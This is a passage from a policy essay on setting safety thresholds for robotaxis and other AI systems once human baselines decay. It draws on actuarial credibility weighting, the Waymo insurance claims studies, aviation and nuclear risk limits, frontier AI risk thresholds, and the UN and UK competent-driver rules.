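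This correction makes the estimate less precise, because 80% of the weight is now on a rate calculated from nine crashes. The confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.6. The 10 million miles give only as much information as about 6 million miles driven by the original mix of people. If no cautious drivers were left, the city would have to take their rate from its old records or from another city.

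Standardisation also corrects only for recorded differences. Suppose the most careful of the cautious drivers switched to robotaxis first, and those still driving cause 3.5 injury crashes per million miles. The adjusted rate would be 4.4, although the original population would still have a rate of 4.0. Narrower groups would reduce this error but leave fewer crashes in each. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), a professional standard for American actuaries, says they should consider this balance and notes that treating unrepresentative groups separately can improve predictions.

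The original shares are the right weights only if the same kinds of people would be driving today without robotaxis. If the city's population has aged, the mix of drivers would have changed anyway. The city could use licence and population records to estimate what that mix would be now.

### Projecting a trend

Even the same people might crash less often after five years of improvements to cars and roads. Actuaries allow for this by applying a yearly rate of change:

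projected rate = old rate × (1 − yearly improvement)^years

If the city assumes a 2% improvement each year over five years, its old rate becomes 4.0 × 0.98^5 = 3.62, and the threshold falls from 3.20 to 2.89. The assumed improvement lowers the threshold more as the baseline ages.

| Assumed yearly improvement | Human rate after 5 years | Threshold after 5 years | Human rate after 20 years | Threshold after 20 years |
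|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 1% | 3.80 | 3.04 | 3.27 | 2.62 |
| 2% | 3.62 | 2.89 | 2.67 | 2.14 |
| 3% | 3.43 | 2.75 | 2.18 | 1.74 |

*Rates and thresholds are in injury crashes per million miles.*

The choice between 1% and 3% changes the threshold by about a tenth after five years and by a third after twenty.

Real crash rates don't improve this smoothly. Between 2022 and 2024, for example, they moved in opposite directions in Phoenix and San Francisco. A city would do better to estimate its trend over many years and from several places where people still do most of the driving. It shouldn't use its own remaining drivers unless it first adjusts for how that group has changed.

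Insurers generally estimate separate trends for how often claims occur and how much each one costs. A regulator similarly needs separate trends for different harms, because they can change at different rates. Better airbags, for example, might turn some deaths into injuries, which would lower the death rate without changing the number of crashes that hurt somebody.

### How life insurers project death rates

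Life insurers and pension funds have the longest experience with changing baselines. Somebody who buys a lifetime pension at 65 may draw it for 30 years, so the price depends on death rates decades in the future. Actuaries start with current death rates by age and sex and apply an assumed yearly improvement. They also keep separate tables for people who buy these pensions, because those people tend to live longer than the general population.

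British actuaries have made mistakes in both directions when projecting death rates. Their 1999 projections underestimated how quickly the rates would fall, especially for people born around 1930. Pensioners were living longer than insurers had budgeted for, and in 2002 the Continuous Mortality Investigation, the profession's research body, issued new projections with faster improvement. Then, from about 2011, the improvement slowed sharply. In March 2019 the same body lowered the age it expected 65-year-old men to reach from 87.4 to 86.9, and 65-year-old women from 89.7 to 89.2.

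The body's present method starts with the recent rate of improvement and moves gradually towards a long-term rate, which each user still has to choose despite decades of data. Actuaries also have to decide which years to ignore. For example, the standard version of the 2020 model gave no weight to deaths in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

Life insurers could correct these mistakes by comparing each year's deaths with their projections. In the example city, the crashes needed to check the assumed 2% improvement disappear along with the human drivers, so a wrong assumption could go unnoticed for decades. An insurer that underestimates improvements in life expectancy also loses its own money, but if a city underestimates improvements in human driving, it sets its threshold too loosely and people on the road suffer the extra crashes.

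### Credibility weighting

The city now has two estimates of what the human rate would be, 3.62 from its old data and 4.0 from its remaining drivers after reweighting. Actuaries combine such estimates with this formula:

estimate = Z × own data + (1 − Z) × other evidence

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years when the average driver has one. This may be a bad driver or an unlucky one, so the best forecast is somewhere between the two rates. The weight depends on how much data there is:

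Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the amount of the group's own data, in the units of exposure, such as miles. The constant k is the amount of data at which the two sources get equal weight. It is a ratio:

k = average random variation within a group ÷ variation between groups' true rates

If chance causes large swings from year to year, k is large and a group's own data get little weight. If groups really do differ widely, k is small, because the other evidence is less informative about any one of them.

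Suppose the city sets k at 40 million miles. At a rate of about 4 injury crashes per million miles, the city is assuming that the projection will typically be off by about 0.3 crashes per million miles. If it expected a typical error of 0.6, k would be about 10 million miles.

With 10 million human miles and a k of 40 million,

Z = 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2

An older method gives a similar answer. Actuaries often give full weight to data with at least 1,082 claims, enough for a 90% chance that the count is within 5% of its expected value. With fewer claims, they divide the number of claims by 1,082 and take the square root to get the weight, as the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains. This would give the city's 65 crashes a weight of 0.25.

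Mahler and Dean advise that an estimate of k within a factor of two is usually good enough. In the example city, halving k to 20 million miles would raise the blended estimate only from 3.69 to 3.74, and doubling it to 80 million would lower it only to 3.66.

The choice of other evidence can matter more. Mahler and Dean recommend evidence that is stable and relevant to the quantity being estimated. The Actuarial Standards Board says actuaries should use it only if it resembles the group's own data, or can be adjusted to resemble it, in characteristics such as demographics and the frequency and severity of claims. Boor's *The Complement of Credibility* also lists statistical independence as a criterion. If the city had estimated its yearly trend from the remaining drivers, both sources could share the same bias, and blending them would not cancel it.

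By these standards, the city's projected baseline is good evidence, since it comes from many people driving in the same place. A similar city where people still drive would be another good source. The national average would be stable but less relevant.

### The example city five years on

The city can now combine the two estimates:

0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 3.62 = 3.69

If it had forgotten to reweight the remaining drivers, it would have calculated

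0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 3.62 = 4.19

| Source of the human rate | Human rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate, unchanged | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Old rate with 2% yearly improvement | 3.62 | 2.89 |
| Remaining drivers | 6.50 | 5.20 |
| Remaining drivers, reweighted | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Blend with reweighting | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| Blend without reweighting | 4.19 | 3.35 |

A robotaxi fleet with 3.2 injury crashes per million miles would fail under the first blend and pass under the second. The mistake would also be hard to spot. People would question a human rate of 6.5 in a city that used to have 4.0, but 4.19 looks plausible.

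Credibility weighting reduces noise but cannot correct selection bias. The formula works only if a group's own data would approach the right answer as they accumulate. The city's remaining drivers are a different population from the one it wants to measure, so more data from them would only bring the estimate closer to 6.5. With 40 million human miles, Z would rise to 0.5, the estimate without reweighting would be 5.06, and the threshold would loosen to 4.05. The city therefore has to correct for who is driving before applying the formula.

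Events that are not independent can also cause problems. Mahler and Dean point out that a few days of icy streets can produce many collisions at once. If the city counted every crash in an ice storm as separate evidence, it would give that year's data too much weight.

The calculation above gives the new data slightly too much weight, because after reweighting they carry only as much information as about 6 million miles. Using that figure for n lowers Z to 0.13 and the estimate to 3.66. Either way, at least 80% of the estimate comes from the old baseline and the assumed 2% improvement. If people eventually drive only 1 million miles a year, Z will be about 0.02, and the city's estimate will depend almost entirely on the old baseline and the assumed trend.

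Combining several years of data would raise n, but the usual formula assumes that the true rate stays the same. *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters* derives weights for when the rate changes. Older years then generally get less weight, so five years of 10 million miles each count for less than 50 million miles driven this year.

### The Swiss Re and Waymo claims studies

Insurance claims can also provide the baseline itself. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for their injuries or damage. The first study used more than 600,000 claims on private passenger vehicles over 125 billion miles of human driving. It adjusted the human claim rates by zip code to match the areas where Waymo's cars drove.

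That study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims and significantly fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. The injury result was encouraging but was based on very little data, since human drivers would be expected to have only about four injury claims over that distance.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Those rates were 88% and 92% below the human baseline, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims. Although two injury claims is a small number, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because even seven, near the upper end of the confidence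 interval, would have been about 70% fewer than 25.

The second study also compared Waymo with people driving newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021) with features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo (2024) reported that its cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group. This answers the objection that the robotaxis looked safe only because the human baseline included old cars.

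The two baselines also suggest roughly how far the human rate might fall as people replace their cars. Waymo's results imply that newer cars have about 15 to 20% fewer claims than the average car, although rounding makes this imprecise. At 2% a year, the example city's human rate would take eight to eleven years to fall that far, so the assumed trend is plausible. But some of the gap may exist because people who buy newer cars drive differently.

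Claims data avoid some of the underreporting in police records. But somebody has to decide to file a claim, and people may be quicker to do so against a large company than against another driver, which would make Waymo look worse. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash, so a recent count may be too low. Liability claims cover only harm for which somebody holds the driver responsible, so a regulator could not use a claim rate directly in a threshold for all injury crashes.

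Waymo employees wrote both studies with Swiss Re staff, and outsiders cannot check the result against Swiss Re's private claims records. The independent IIHS study offers some reassurance here too. The insurers that hold the best data on human drivers may also want robotaxi companies as customers. In September 2026, Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, starting in Germany, that covers insurance, claims handling and safety research (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). A European regulator that wants a claims baseline should ask for access to the underlying data.

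### Credibility weights for Waymo's crashes

Jang applied the credibility formula to Waymo's crash record to show how an insurer might set prices for a city with little robotaxi data. Jang counted 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Many of these crashes were minor, so the crash rates in the paper are much higher than Waymo's injury-crash rates.

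| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

*The other evidence for each city is the overall rate of 5.59.*

The weights correspond to a k of about 56 million miles, the same order of magnitude as the example city's 40 million. However, this k describes differences between robotaxi cities rather than errors in a projected human rate.

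Austin's result shows why a regulator should be careful with this method. Austin had the highest measured rate of the four cities, but its blended rate is almost the same as San Francisco's and Los Angeles's. An insurer with policies in many cities can accept that, because errors in different places tend to cancel out. A regulator checking whether a fleet is safe enough in Austin could miss a real local problem by relying on the blended rate. It should look at Austin's own rate first and use the blended rate only as a secondary check.

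In this case the measured rate may be too high. The federal reports don't include mileage, so Jang divided Waymo's recent miles among the cities according to their shares of its total mileage through December 2025. Waymo's service in Austin was newer, so the city probably had a larger share of recent miles than of the total, and more miles would mean a lower crash rate.

The paper also tested a more elaborate model that gives the most weight to data from cities with similar streets and pedestrian traffic. With only four cities, this model predicted crashes in a left-out city no better than a simpler one that treated all cities alike, though both did far better than applying one average rate everywhere. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities for the elaborate model to show a reliable advantage over another way of measuring similarity.

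The model's forecasts for new cities are hard to believe. For Boston, it gave a median of 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a range from 0.14 to 8.28. It drew most heavily on data from San Francisco, where the rate was 6.98, and the rate in Phoenix was 2.90, also well above the forecast. The forecast may be so low because the model attributes much of the observed crash rate to one software version and doesn't carry that effect over to Boston. A city should check such a model's forecasts against the raw rates before using it to set a threshold.

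Software updates pose a broader problem for credibility weighting. After a major update, the new version has almost no data of its own, and data from the old version count as other evidence.

### Insuring AI without a claims history

For most AI systems, insurers have no claims record to update. In July 2026, after the IIHS published its results on robotaxis, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, said insurers still needed credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of claims, and on repair costs, before they could price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A crash rate alone provides only part of that data.

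Standard car, property and liability policies don't usually cover the risks of self-driving cars and humanoid robots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes some insurers starting to design policies that do. Charging by the day or the mile ties the price to exposure. If insurers record those days and miles, they can later use them as the denominator for claim rates.

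Other insurers exclude the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The trade publication Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions that July. An insurer may exclude AI only because nobody can estimate the losses, or because one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, so an exclusion doesn't show that the insurer considers AI especially dangerous. Credibility weighting works poorly when one fault can cause many claims, because those claims aren't independent.

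Insurance can also cover the risk that an AI system gets worse. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering such cover through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. The policy pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer needs no human baseline, but the policy would not pay out for a tool that was poor from the start and stayed that way.

Insurance premiums give some indication of safety, since insurers lose money when they underestimate risk, but they reflect the cost of claims as well as their number. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's October 2026 warning that fewer injuries might not reduce robotaxi companies' liability losses in American courts. "Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards. If juries award far more against a robotaxi company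 than against an ordinary driver, its premiums could rise while its cars injure fewer people. Premiums can also be low because a policy caps its payments or excludes the worst outcomes. A regulator therefore needs the insurer's counts of claims and exposure, not just its prices, to judge whether a system meets a harm threshold.

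## Replacing the human comparison with a fixed number

An insurer needs the best current estimate of a risk, but a regulator can set a fixed limit instead. The example city could write 3.2 injury crashes per million miles into its rule and stop estimating how people would drive today. A fixed number needs its own justification, unlike a frozen baseline, which is a human baseline that is not updated after a stated date. Several of the best-known limits in other industries started from an old accident record, and regulators kept them long after the record had changed.

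### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", a fault or combination of faults that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to Concorde. British regulators worked it out in the 1960s, in three steps:

- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
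- Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's own systems, so the systems of a new design should cause no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only the first figure was close to a recorded value. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the European guidance *AMJ25.1309 Change15* says the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the risk the regulators meant to allow.

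The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. But the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, because its guidance sets the limit only as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The FAA leaves some hazards out of the probability calculation. It exempts certain evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out a probability, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also considers errors by crews and maintenance workers infeasible to quantify at present. Nobody can test every possible state of complex software, so manufacturers may use "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing and checking requirements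 that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

These exceptions weaken aviation as a precedent for AI. The one-in-a-billion limit works best for parts that fail at known rates, such as pumps and sensors. A robotaxi that misreads a cyclist's hand signal has no broken part. Aviation engineers would treat the misreading as a design error and try to prevent it through the development process.

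### The target for automatic landing

Automatic landing is a closer parallel to the robotaxi, because a machine took over a task for which pilots already had a safety record. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group, demonstrated a working system in 1950. Before airlines could use such systems, British regulators wanted them to cause no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings, a target based on pilots' own landing accidents.

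The target was demanding. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, large jets worldwide had about 1.5 accidents that destroyed the aircraft per million flights over the 15 years to 1990. That rate is 15 times the target, although it covers every phase of flight, not just landing.

Airlines most needed automatic landing in fog too thick for a pilot to see the runway. Pilots did not attempt those landings, so there was no human accident rate to compare the system against. The regulators instead applied a standard taken from ordinary landings. An AI regulator could do the same for tasks that no human has ever performed, as long as a related task has a good record.

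Engineers could not check the target by counting accidents because there were too few landings, so they had to argue from the design that the system met it. The research unit had made a little over 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958, and even by 1980 the Trident airliner had made only about 50,000 in service. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) explains that the military version of the system had a single channel, so one fault could disable it. The Trident had three channels, which compared their outputs and disconnected any channel whose output differed from the others.

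Regulators also approved the system in steps. At first the pilot had to see the runway from 200 feet up. Regulators lowered that height as the equipment became more accurate, and in 1979 they approved Tridents to land in zero visibility. Airlines could therefore start using automatic landing long before anyone could justify landing completely blind. A city could similarly restrict a new robotaxi to easy streets instead of loosening the harm threshold.

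A target for fatal accidents leaves out lesser harms. Ferrier reports that early Tridents sometimes landed hard and that inspectors found fatigue cracks in some of their wings in the 1970s. The airline scrapped the affected aircraft.

### What happened to the number as flying became safer

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit has not changed since Concorde. When the FAA revised the rule in 2024, it added a category for "hazardous" failures, one step below catastrophic ones. It kept the old values on the grounds that aircraft designed under the whole set of requirements have remained acceptably safe. The FAA also says that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", although British regulators derived them from an accident rate.

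Flying has become much safer in the meantime. In recent years airlines have had roughly one fatal accident per five million flights. At about two hours a flight, that is one per ten million hours from all causes, which is as much as the British regulators once allowed for aircraft systems alone. Repeating their calculation with this rate gives a limit ten times stricter:

10⁻⁷ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

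The outdated number has probably done little damage, because the ban on catastrophic single failures and the rest of the rules still apply. A regulator that had only the number would hold new aircraft to the accident record of the 1960s.

The limit's inventors never considered electric air taxis, but the International Federation of Airworthiness describes a plan by the European aviation regulator to apply 10⁻⁹ per hour to those carrying passengers over congested areas. The derivation assumed 100 failure conditions in a typical large aircraft. An air taxi may have more or fewer, so the same limit for each condition could produce a different total risk.

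### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its risk limits relative to the other risks people face. Its 1986 policy statement said that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and defined "significant" numerically. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

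The commission took an American's yearly risk of accidental death as about 5 in 10,000 and of fatal cancer as about 2 in 1,000:

prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year

As written, the goals are relative and should change with the background risks. In practice the two numbers have not changed, and guidance the commission endorsed in 2020 for advanced reactors still uses them.

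Keeping the permitted risk from reactors fixed prevented it from rising for reasons unrelated to reactors. Accidents killed about 40 in every 100,000 Americans in 1986 and about 68 in 2022, and the increase came largely from drug overdoses, most of which official statistics count as accidents. Recalculating the goal each year would have raised the permitted risk by about 70%. This would have been baseline drift, even though the threshold never involved humans doing the same task.

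As Koessler and colleagues describe, the commission uses the goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements, rather than as a simple pass mark for each plant. Engineers can then check a plant against specific requirements, which is easier than proving a risk of 5 in ten million.

### Britain's two levels and the duty between them

British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as "unacceptable" and one below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Whoever creates a risk between those levels must keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the harm it would prevent.

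Suppose the example city sets an upper limit of 3.2 injury crashes per million miles and a broadly acceptable level of 0.2. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a year at a rate of 1.0 has 50 injury crashes, and better sensors would prevent five of them. If the city values preventing an injury crash at $200,000, the sensors are worth $1 million a year. The company would have to fit them if they cost $1.5 million, since that is more than the benefit but not grossly more. It could probably refuse if they cost $20 million. British regulators have no single ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and Koessler and colleagues note complaints that the principle is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

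A company must do better than the upper limit if it can do so at reasonable cost. This duty matters because the limit is out of date. When the British safety regulator published its framework in 1988, the limit of one in 10,000 was close to the average risk of dying on the road, which was about one in 11,000 in Great Britain that year. By 2023 that risk had fallen to about one in 41,000, so the limit is now roughly four times the everyday risk that once made it seem reasonable. The duty, however, becomes stricter when the price of sensors falls, even if nobody revises the limit.

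### Europe's figure for automated vehicles

The European Union has suggested a fixed number for driving. Under Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A note to that requirement gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for vehicles entering the market, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The regulation does not include the calculation.

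American data give a rough idea of how strict this is. In 2022 Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, or about 114 billion hours at Goodall's average car speed of 28 miles an hour, and about 42,500 people died on the roads. That is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly four times the European figure. European roads are safer than American ones, so the gap would be smaller there.

Measuring by hours also makes the limit stricter per mile for faster vehicles. Robotaxis that average 20 miles an hour would cover 200 million miles in ten million hours, so they would be allowed one death per 200 million miles. If people in the example city cause one per 100 million, the robotaxis would have to be twice as safe. Automated cars on a motorway at 60 miles an hour would be allowed only one death per 600 million miles.

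The figure is not a binding limit, because a manufacturer may use other measures and methods if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport in the same area. This keeps the human comparison in the rule as an alternative, so the problem of what to do when similar transport is also automated remains.

### Explicit risk thresholds for frontier AI

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company is accepting. Thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same policy could permit very different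 amounts of expected harm.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies and regulators first state how much risk is acceptable, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, a company might say that its system must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then build a risk model of the steps from a capability to that harm. The company would use this model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and test its AI systems against that threshold.

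One argument for this approach is that it focuses on harm to society and lets a company compare different dangers in the same units when deciding where to focus its safety work. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. And because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can replace them as better ones appear.

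The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents from which to calculate a rate, and experts have a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. An explicit limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate.

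Uncertainty compounds quickly when a risk model multiplies several probabilities. Suppose a company accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its model multiplies four probabilities to reach a best estimate of 1 in 100,000. The estimate is a tenth of the limit. But if each probability could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 either way. The true risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 1,200, and the upper end is about eight times the limit.

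Koessler and colleagues accept this objection as a reason not to use risk thresholds as strict pass marks. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform those decisions, not determine them. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Risk thresholds could carry more weight if risk estimates improve. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still found a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change.

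This compromise is sensible, and it resembles how American regulators use the nuclear goals. Poor risk estimates are a good reason not to approve a model merely because its calculated risk is slightly below a limit, but they are a weaker reason not to state a limit. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it states one.

Whoever writes the limit also has to define what it covers. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, for which regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If an AI company instead split one danger into ten scenarios and kept the original limit for each, it would permit ten times the risk. The period matters too, because a limit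 on harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a weapon that took three years to build.

### The judgement behind the number

A fixed number can look more scientific than it is. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable annual probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Different benefits and costs may justify some of that 100,000-fold range. But regulators seem to have copied many of their limits from other industries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

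The example city can show how it set its limit by publishing the limit with the human rate of 4.0, the year and streets that rate came from, and the 20% improvement the city chose. Anyone could then redo the calculation when an input changed, as with aviation's three steps. If the city published only "3.2", later officials would have to guess whether the limit was meant to protect passengers, match the drivers of the time or help a new industry.

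Regulators would also need a reason to change a fixed limit. Once good robotaxis cause 1.0 injury crash per million miles, a limit of 3.2 no longer excludes much, and a company could introduce a fleet more than three times as dangerous as its competitors'. Heart-valve regulators had this problem when they kept old pass marks for years after valves improved.

### Rate limits and total harm

Even a limit that stays suitably strict controls only the rate of harm:

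total harm = rate × exposure

Howard (1992), in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*, noted that the fatal accident rate for airliners had barely moved for more than 15 years while the world fleet grew, so the rate would have to fall substantially for the number of accidents to go down. Howard argued that this would take planned improvements and new targets for the whole air transport system, including air traffic control and flight operations as well as aircraft.

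An American programme later aimed to reduce the number of fatal airline accidents to two a year within ten years. According to *Safer Skies*, an account from the airline pilots' union ALPA, American airlines had averaged 5.3 a year in the mid-1990s. The industry reached the goal in five years. Keeping to a fixed number of accidents a year requires a lower accident rate as traffic grows. However, so few accidents happen each year that one or two can decide whether the industry meets the goal.

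In the example city, people once drove 100 million miles a year and had 400 injury crashes. Suppose robotaxis with a rate of 3.2 injury crashes per million miles take over half of that driving. The total falls to 360, with 200 crashes among human drivers and 160 among robotaxis. Robotaxis then become so cheap that people take many extra trips, and the fleet's mileage doubles to 100 million. Robotaxis now have 320 crashes and the city has 520, even though every company has complied with the limit. To bring the total back to 400, the robotaxi rate would have to fall to 2.0 or lower.

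A cap on the number of robotaxi crashes alone could stop robotaxis from replacing more dangerous human drivers. The city would do better to track all injury crashes on its roads and lower the permitted robotaxi crash rate if new trips push the total up. It might also decide that the extra trips are worth some extra crashes, particularly for people who could not travel before, but a rate limit would allow those crashes without anyone deciding whether they were acceptable.

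Limits for individual AI models have the same gap. If each model may add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, 50 models with independent risks could together add about 1 in 200.

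## Judging conduct against a careful and competent human

Courts decide whether a person drove badly by asking what a careful and competent driver would have done in the same place. They don't need to know the local crash rate, which doesn't show how any one driver behaved on a particular day. A regulator can judge a robotaxi the same way. In the example city, a robotaxi that speeds past a cyclist with a few inches to spare fails this test, whether people there still drive 100 million miles a year or no longer drive at all.

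Conduct is an attractive basis for a threshold because regulators can still use a description of good driving after good drivers have stopped driving. They don't need a population of humans to measure. The difficulty is turning the description into a test that a vehicle can pass or fail.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments at a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The rules come in two parallel texts because there are two treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where a regulator must approve a vehicle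 before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China.

Regulation No. 185 can't bind anyone before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The other text has legal force only where a country writes it into its own law, which the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't do.

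Both texts are based on two general requirements. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that, under the January 2026 draft, a system had to pose no "unreasonable safety risk" and drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The draft of Regulation No. 185 describes the second as a "general concept" and requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

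Neither phrase comes with a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's driving requirements as qualitative. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task and try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

Manufacturers must support their claims mainly with evidence about their processes. They must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Each vehicle must record safety data. After launch, the manufacturer must report serious events promptly and submit performance data every year. Sandhu and colleagues add that the rules assume the software won't teach itself new driving behaviour on the road. A co-chair of the drafting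 group told governments in March 2026 that the rules rely on these processes more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American trade group for carmakers, supported adopting the global text but objected that it does not define the human driver or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. The group also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because dirt can block a sensor, other people behave unpredictably, and no vehicle can stop instantly. It asked American regulators to develop measurable tests for specific scenarios instead.

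A guidance document, due for adoption in March 2027, will address part of this complaint. Under a July 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer should explain how it has interpreted the competent and careful driver. It may use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and no approach would be presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard while assuming quite different drivers. It would help an approval authority to establish which driver a company means before looking at test results.

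Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 also have no matching provision for assessing them, as British officials pointed out in a paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Once the statement is final, the secretary must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

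Most of the ten draft principles describe conduct. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, take particular care around vulnerable people and respond properly to emergency services. One principle is about results. The vehicle should improve road safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

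The government chose behaviours partly because people already think in those terms. In six public workshops, participants readily described careful and competent driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom by statistics. An assessor can also observe behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale, whereas crash figures are available only afterwards. After a crash, officials can compare the vehicle's driving with the same list.

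The paper rejects two numerical alternatives for now: requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or matching the safest few percent of them. Britain has no large self-driving fleets, so collecting enough data would take years. Risk varies between types of road, and official statistics miss some collisions. Some police forces have also had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. There will be more robotaxi data as fleets grow, but data on human drivers may be running short by then.

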